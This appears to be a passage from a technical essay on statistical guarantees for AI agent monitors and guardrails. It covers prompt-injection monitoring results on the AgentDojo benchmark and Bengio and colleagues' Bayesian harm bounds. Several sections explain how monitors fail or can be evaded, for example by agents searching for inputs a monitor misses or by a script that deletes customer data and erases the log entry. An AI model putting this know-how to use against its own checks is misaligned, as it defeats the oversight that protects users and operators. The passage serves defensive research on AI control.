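AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent's tools return. Gao's monitors read the agent's state just after the agent received this material and predicted whether it would carry out the instructions. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt.

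A monitor can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still catch no harmful cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. This would happen if every harmful case scored higher than 92% of harmless ones and lower than the other 8%, because a threshold that flagged only 5% of harmless cases would be above every harmful score. The 0.92 was also measured on single attempts, whereas the alarm rule judged ten attempts at the same task together. A false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the case, so the threshold had to be higher than the scores of nearly all safe attempts.

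Other AgentDojo monitors failed in the opposite way. At the 10% setting, the monitor that used only the last token's activations raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-based and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). For the activation monitor, the calibration data had given an upper bound of 8.9%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time. The distribution had almost certainly shifted, even though only the tasks differed, not the agent, monitor or benchmark.

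The result also depends on what counts as one case. When Gao counted a single attempt per case and recalibrated, the text-based monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% setting fell from 20.0% to 8.8%, and the share of harmful cases it caught rose from 58% to 64%. A company that lets its agent retry tasks therefore can't use a threshold calibrated on single attempts.

On the refusal data, where the task was to predict whether a model would refuse a request, training specifically for low false-alarm rates raised detection at the 10% setting from 77.8% to 81.1% but lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. Gao treats this as exploratory because the test results were already known. The AgentDojo test had only 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum set beforehand, so its detection rates are imprecise. With none of the 38 caught, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 9%.

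### What a guarantee leaves out

A limit on false alarms doesn't give the probability that a flagged task is harmful, because that probability also depends on the base rate and on the share of harmful tasks the monitor catches. The company therefore can't use the limit alone to calculate the expected harm from an action.

The guarantees are also marginal, which means they average over all kinds of cases. If a company has ten clients with equal numbers of harmless tasks, a monitor that flags half of one client's harmless tasks and none of the others' would still meet a 5% limit. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, the text-based monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall at the 5% setting, but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. All the detections were also on Slack tasks. Conditional guarantees, which hold within each group, require enough labelled cases in each group. For 20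 groups, each with its own 5% limit at 95% confidence, the company needs 20 × 59 = 1,180 harmless tasks. If all 20 limits have to hold at once with 95% confidence, it needs 117 per group, or 2,340 in total.

Severe harms are a problem because the proof requires an upper bound on the loss. Suppose the company wants to limit the average harm to 0.1 hours per task. If no deletion can take more than 15 hours to repair, B/(n + 1) is small enough once the company has 149 labelled tasks. If the worst deletion could take 10,000 hours, the company needs 99,999 tasks, even if none of them ends in a deletion. If repair time has no upper limit, no number of tasks is enough. The company could cap the loss at 100 hours, which would reduce the requirement to 999 tasks, but the guarantee would then not cover any repair time beyond 100 hours.

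Reusing the same test data also weakens the guarantees. Suppose the company tests 20 monitors on the same 59 harmless tasks, with thresholds fixed in advance, and each monitor has a true false-alarm rate just above 5%. Each then has nearly a 5% chance of flagging none of the tasks and so passing the test. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. Training the agent against the monitor, or searching for inputs the monitor misses, weakens the guarantees more, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones.

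### Weighted and online versions

Defenders of these methods reply that the assumptions can be relaxed. If only the mix of inputs changes, each labelled case can receive a weight w_i, its kind's new share divided by the old one, as in the earlier correction for such a shift. The condition for the threshold becomes

$$\frac{w_1L_1(\lambda)+\dots+w_nL_n(\lambda)+w_{n+1}B}{w_1+\dots+w_n+w_{n+1}}\le\alpha$$

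The guarantee then holds for the new mix, provided that the weights are right, every kind of input occurs in the calibration data, and each kind is as dangerous as before. Weighting can also require many more labels. Suppose 9 of the company's 99 harmless tasks are of a kind that is now ten times as common, and the other 90 are of a kind that is now a tenth as common. The weights of the labelled tasks still add up to 99, but a new task of the more common kind has a weight of 10. The correction term is then 10/(99 + 10), or 9.2%, so no threshold can meet a 5% limit for such tasks.

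Feng and colleagues propose weights based on how often people use each app, and clip very large or small weights to keep the result stable. Clipping makes the guarantee approximate, because an app that has become ten times as common might count as only five times as common. They also split their data by blocks of consecutive actions to deal with actions that depend on one another, but this helps only if the blocks are close to independent.

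Online versions drop the assumption about the distribution altogether and adjust the threshold after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach for prediction sets in 2021. For false alarms, with L_t equal to 1 if the monitor flags harmless task t and 0 otherwise, a simple rule is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(L_t-\alpha)$$

where η sets the size of the steps. Each false alarm raises the threshold, and each harmless task that passes lowers it slightly. Adding up the changes over T harmless tasks gives

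$$\text{average loss}=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta T}$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range. When the threshold is above 1, the monitor flags nothing and the threshold falls, and when it is below 0, the monitor flags everything and the threshold rises. The average loss therefore exceeds α by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). With η = 0.05, this bound is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 harmless tasks and 0.2 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of tasks, including one an attacker chose.

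This rule requires someone to establish the true outcome of each task before the next adjustment, and its limit applies only to the long-run average. A monitor could meet the limit by flagging everything on one day in twenty and nothing on the others. With the signs reversed, the same rule can limit misses, but it reacts only after a miss. Following a run of missed deletions with a period of extra caution can keep the average within the limit, but it doesn't recover deleted data that had no other copy.

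## Bounding the probability of harm with Bayesian predictors

Conformal guarantees limit the average loss over many cases, not the risk of the particular command an agent is about to run. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that would limit the risk of each action. Before each action, it calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a chosen limit.

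The calculation starts from a set of theories, each a complete description of how the world produces observations. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any action in any situation. It also has a prior weight, chosen before seeing the data, and a posterior weight proportional to the prior weight times the probability the theory gave to the data. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues for keeping every theory that the data don't contradict, because ordinary training can settle on one of them while others remain possible.

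### Why the average can be too low

Suppose the agent wants to run a command that clears a folder. Under one theory, with posterior weight 0.95, the folder holds temporary files and the command has a 0.01 chance of deleting something it shouldn't. Under another, with weight 0.05, the folder is linked to a production database and the chance is 0.90. The posterior average is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0545, which is below the company's blocking threshold of 0.067, so the command runs. If the database theory is correct, the true risk is more than sixteen times the average.

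As with an ensemble of rival models, the average is still the right probability for a single decision if the weights are right. But if the two theories apply to all folders of this type, the expected number of deletions over 900 such commands is 49, while the actual number will be either about 9 or about 810, depending on which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their probabilities lets the others outvote the one who is right. The highest probability that any member gives is always at least as high as the right member's. However, a broad set of theories will include one that predicts disaster for almost any command, so a guardrail that used the maximum over all of them would block almost everything. The propositions therefore take the maximum only over theories that are still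 plausible, and they differ in how they define plausible.

### Independent observations

Proposition 3.3 assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes a finite or countable set of theories that make different predictions, including the true one with a positive prior weight. Let w_i be the posterior weight of theory i and h_i the probability of harm that theory i assigns to the action, with an asterisk marking the true theory. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product w_i h_i and uses that theory's h_i as the bound. In the folder example, the database theory has the larger product (0.045, against 0.0095), so the guardrail picks it and blocks the command.

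The proof relies on a classical result by Doob. Under these assumptions, the true theory's weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it is larger than any other theory's. Write w̃ and h̃ for the weight and harm probability of the theory with the largest product. Then

$$w^*\tilde h \;\ge\; \tilde w\,\tilde h \;\ge\; w^*h^*$$

and dividing by w* gives h̃ ≥ h*. The true theory needs only the largest weight, not most of the weight, so the bound can hold while the average is still too low. If the true theory has weight 0.30 and gives 0.50, and seven rivals with weight 0.10 each give zero, the average is 0.15 and the bound is 0.50.

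But nobody knows when that point has been reached. If the temporary-files theory gave 0.05 instead of 0.01, its product would be 0.0475, just above the database theory's 0.045. The "bound" would then be 0.05, even if the true risk were 0.90.

The guarantee takes longer to start when harms are rare. On average, each observation increases the logarithm of the odds of the true theory against a rival by a fixed amount, the relative entropy, which measures how far apart their predictions are. Suppose the rival starts with 100 times the weight. If 5% of tasks end in a deletion and the rival predicts 1%, the two theories have equal weight after about 110 labelled tasks on average. If the true rate is 0.2% and the rival predicts 0.1%, this takes about 12,000 tasks.

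### Observations that depend on earlier actions

An agent's observations aren't independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees later. Without independence, the true theory's weight need not approach 1, but it is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight.

To see why, consider the quantity W = 1/w*, which rises when the true theory loses weight. If the true theory gives an observation z the probability p*(z), and the weighted average over all theories is m(z), then Bayes' theorem multiplies w* by p*(z)/m(z), and so multiplies W by m(z)/p*(z). The observation really does occur with probability p*(z). The average factor is therefore

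$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{p^*(z)}=\sum_z m(z)\le 1$$

where the sum covers the observations that the true theory considers possible. A quantity like W, whose expected next value never exceeds its present one, is a supermartingale.

Suppose the true theory starts with weight 0.01 and predicts a deletion with probability 0.50, while its only rival has weight 0.99 and predicts one with probability 0.10. W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's weight, starts at 100. It falls to 20.8 after a deletion and rises to 179.2 after a harmless task. Under the true theory both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 100.

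Ville's inequality, which also underlies the previous section's sequential test for monitors, limits the probability that such a quantity ever grows large. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding a share, the chance that it ever rises to 20 times its purchase price is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise buying it and selling at that price would be profitable on average. Similarly, the probability that the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight q* is at least 1 − δ. For example, if q* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the weight has at least a 95% chance of always staying at or above 0.0005.

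Proposition 4.3 turns this directly into a bound. Since w* is at least δq*, the true risk h* is at most w*h*/(δq*), and replacing the true theory by whichever theory has the largest product can only increase the result:

$$h^*\;\le\;\frac{\max_i\, w_ih_i}{\delta\,q^*}$$

With the same numbers, the denominator is 0.0005, so the proposition's bound is 2,000 times the largest product. A theory with a posterior weight of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.1 has a product of 0.001, which makes the bound at least 2. This is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Collecting more data may not help, because even a theory with nearly all the weight and a harm probability of 0.001 gives a bound of about 2.

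Proposition 4.5 avoids the multiplication. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. The combined weight never exceeds 1, so it keeps every theory with a weight of at least α. If α is less than δq*, it therefore keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

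Suppose four theories remain for a command, and α is 0.0004.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Product | Kept by Proposition 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| B | 0.0989 | 0.02 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| C | 0.0010 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | No |

The posterior average is 0.003. Proposition 3.3 uses theory B and gives 0.02, Proposition 4.5 gives 0.10, and Proposition 4.3 gives about 4. Only the last two values would lead the company to block the command. If D is the true theory and started with a weight of 0.01, the guarantee fails here, as it can in at most 5% of cases.

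The 5% covers all actions at all steps together, so the company doesn't have to divide it among its tasks. But the bound is deliberately too high for most actions and isn't a forecast. For 900 commands like this one, adding the bounds gives 90 deletions, while adding the posterior averages gives about 3.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features earned a reward. The reward for choosing an arm was the number of rewarded features it had, plus normally distributed noise. The agent knew the arms' features and learned about the hidden list from its rewards. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was one theory with equal prior weight, so the researchers could calculate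 the posterior exactly.

If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was the best arm's expected average reward, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The results cover 10,000 episodes for each of several harm limits.

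| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory (a "cheating" comparison) | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Proposition 3.3 | Very cautious, although the observations weren't independent |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Rejected almost everything, so few deaths and little reward |
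| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Rejected little, so frequent deaths and, up to a point, more reward |

At intermediate values of α, the bound from Proposition 4.5 performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The proposition may also provide no guarantee at these values. With a prior weight of 1/1,024 on the truth, it guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005.

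In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or explosions. The bound from Proposition 4.5 was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theory requires. But for large α, it usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 0.5. The good overall result came from the less dangerous arms, so it is little evidence that the bound is reliable for the more dangerous ones, which matter most.

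The deaths under the guardrail that was given the true theory happened for a different reason, which is that the limit of 0.1 applies to each step and an episode can have 25 steps. If every step has a risk of 0.1, the chance of death is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping it to 5% per episode would require a limit of about 0.002 per step. A company that wanted at most a 5% chance of any deletion in 10,000 tasks would need a limit of about 0.000005 per task, and every theory the guardrail kept would have to give a probability that low.

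### Testing the premises

All the propositions require the true theory to have a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show what can happen otherwise. Suppose, similarly, that half the tasks of a certain kind end in a deletion, but the only theories available put the rate at 90% or 10%. Each task then shifts the odds between the two theories by a factor of nine, toward the 90% theory if it ends in a deletion and toward the 10% theory if it doesn't, so the posterior never converges. Harmless tasks are certain to outnumber harmful ones by four at some point, and the 90% theory's weight then falls to about 0.00015. A guardrail with α = 0.0004 drops that theory and reports a bound of 10%, although the true rate is 50%.

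With independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, even if the truth isn't among them. But the closest theory may predict harm poorly, because rare harms contribute little to the overall fit. Suppose half of all tasks are long and 1 in 1,000 ends in a deletion, independently of length. One theory has the right deletion rate but predicts that 60% of tasks are long. A second has the right share of long tasks but predicts deletions in only 1 in 10,000. The relative entropy is 0.020 for the first theory and 0.0014 for the second, so the posterior favours the second, which understates the probability of harm tenfold.

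A broader set of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it spreads the prior weight more thinly. If a theory's prior weight halves with every bit needed to describe it, a theory that takes 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Proposition 4.5 still holds, but if the true theory is that long, α has to be smaller than this weight. For nearly any action, the guardrail will then probably keep some theory that predicts harm.

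The second premise is that someone can compute the posteriors. This was easy with the 1,024 theories that ten yes-or-no features gave, but 100 features would give about 10³⁰. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic because neural-network estimates of the posterior can approach the true posterior with more computation, without unlimited data. More computation would bring the guardrail closer to what Proposition 4.5 assumes, but it would not supply the observations that Proposition 3.3 needs before its bound takes effect, or add the true theory to a set that lacks it.

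Harm also has to be recorded correctly. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs, and an otherwise identical theory describes when the records show harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights. If the agent then proposes a script that deletes customer data and erases the log entry, the first theory gives a harm probability near 1 and the second gives one near 0. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the posterior average is about 0.01 and the script runs. The guardrail from Proposition 4.5 blocks the script if α is small enough for it to keep both theories.

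This protection applies mainly to the first act of tampering. If the script runs and the log stays clean, that result supports the theory about records, and the true theory loses weight, perhaps a lot. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that a system could avoid tampering for the first time, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

The last premise concerns the agent that proposes the actions. Proposition 4.5 holds for all actions at once, so with exact posteriors an agent couldn't defeat it by choosing actions carefully. This protection doesn't extend to approximate estimators. If an estimator badly underestimates the risk of 1 in 10,000 commands, an agent that considers 10,000 random commands has a 63% chance of encountering at least one such error, and training could make the agent better at finding them. Ray (2026) also notes in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking an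 action can change what the agent proposes next, so neither fixed scores nor records of the agent running without a guardrail are generally enough to determine the risk with the guardrail in place.

### Open problems and proposed answers

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems themselves.

| Problem | Their proposed answer |
|---|---|
| The guardrail may greatly overestimate harm and block useful actions | Let a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent |
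| Exact posteriors take too long to compute | Train a neural network in advance to estimate them quickly, helped by random sampling |
| The guardrail has to search for a cautious theory before each action | Sample theories in a way that favours high-scoring ones |
| A complete theory of the world is too large to handle | Derive bounds from partial explanations, like people's cautious stories about what could go wrong |
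| People describe harm in ordinary language | Learn to translate descriptions into formal events, with probabilities for different interpretations |
| The estimator will make errors that an agent might exploit | None yet |

A faster search can make the guardrail underestimate the probability of harm, because missing a theory with a high harm probability can only lower the maximum. A theory with a posterior weight of 0.0005 has a 61% chance of being missing from 1,000 theories sampled in proportion to their weights, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 6,000 samples. Favouring theories with high harm probabilities should help, but the guarantee then depends on how well the search works.

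Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, when danger is a nontrivial property of a program's behavior, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and let every other program run. The Bayesian bound is consistent with this result because a guardrail that uses it may block harmless actions and may fail with probability δ.

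### Estimating the posterior with a neural network

Bengio's group has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he co-leads. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents the group's approach, Scientist AI, as a possible safer path. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes two parts, one that estimates probabilities and one that generates hypotheses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the first part a predictor and said its training is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior over questions in natural language.

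*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The training data distinguish facts, such as direct measurements, from claims, such as "someone wrote that this command is safe". The predictor has to estimate whether a claim is true instead of imitating the person who made it. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, so it has no incentive to influence events.

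The guardrail in this design compares the predictor's probability of harm if an answer is released with its probability if the answer is withheld, and withholds the answer if the log-odds rise by at least a set amount. These probabilities are estimates of posterior averages, no longer the maximum over plausible theories, so a dangerous theory counts only in proportion to its weight. A theory with a small weight can still trigger the guardrail. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the answer is withheld. If releasing it raises the probability to 0.90 under a theory with weight 0.05 and leaves it at 0.001 under the others, the average rises to 0.046 and the odds increase by a factor of 48.

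But a limit on log-odds doesn't limit expected harm. An answer that raises the probability of a 15-hour loss from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.015 hours to the expected loss, while one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.18 adds about 1.2 hours, although both roughly double the odds. To compare the risk with what it would lose by blocking the answer, a company would first have to convert the log-odds back to probabilities.

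The central theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that increases the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even behind the guardrail. Group all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a group. Then

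$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\,R$$

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are both small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training does not reward causing harm.

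They illustrate the first claim with a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns each. If 1% of predictors make the necessary error on any one turn and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative. Without independence, the share could be as high as 1%, since a predictor that generally fails to recognise gradual manipulation would make the same error on every turn. They allow for this kind of problem in their appendix, where they note that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

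The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior instead of the true probabilities. If the data contain too little about a hazard, the ideal posterior can underestimate it, and so will a predictor that copies the posterior perfectly. A limit on each answer also does not ensure a limit on the whole deployment, which requires a separate assumption. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.001 to 0.13.

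LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that it doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. Honest mistakes distort estimates of expected harm as much as any others do. If a predictor without hidden goals assigned a 0.01 probability of harm to commands with a true risk of 0.13, the company's forecast would still be too low by a factor of 13.

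LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave most of the empirical work for later, including tests of whether the predictor is as cautious as the theory requires. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among predictors with similar training losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.
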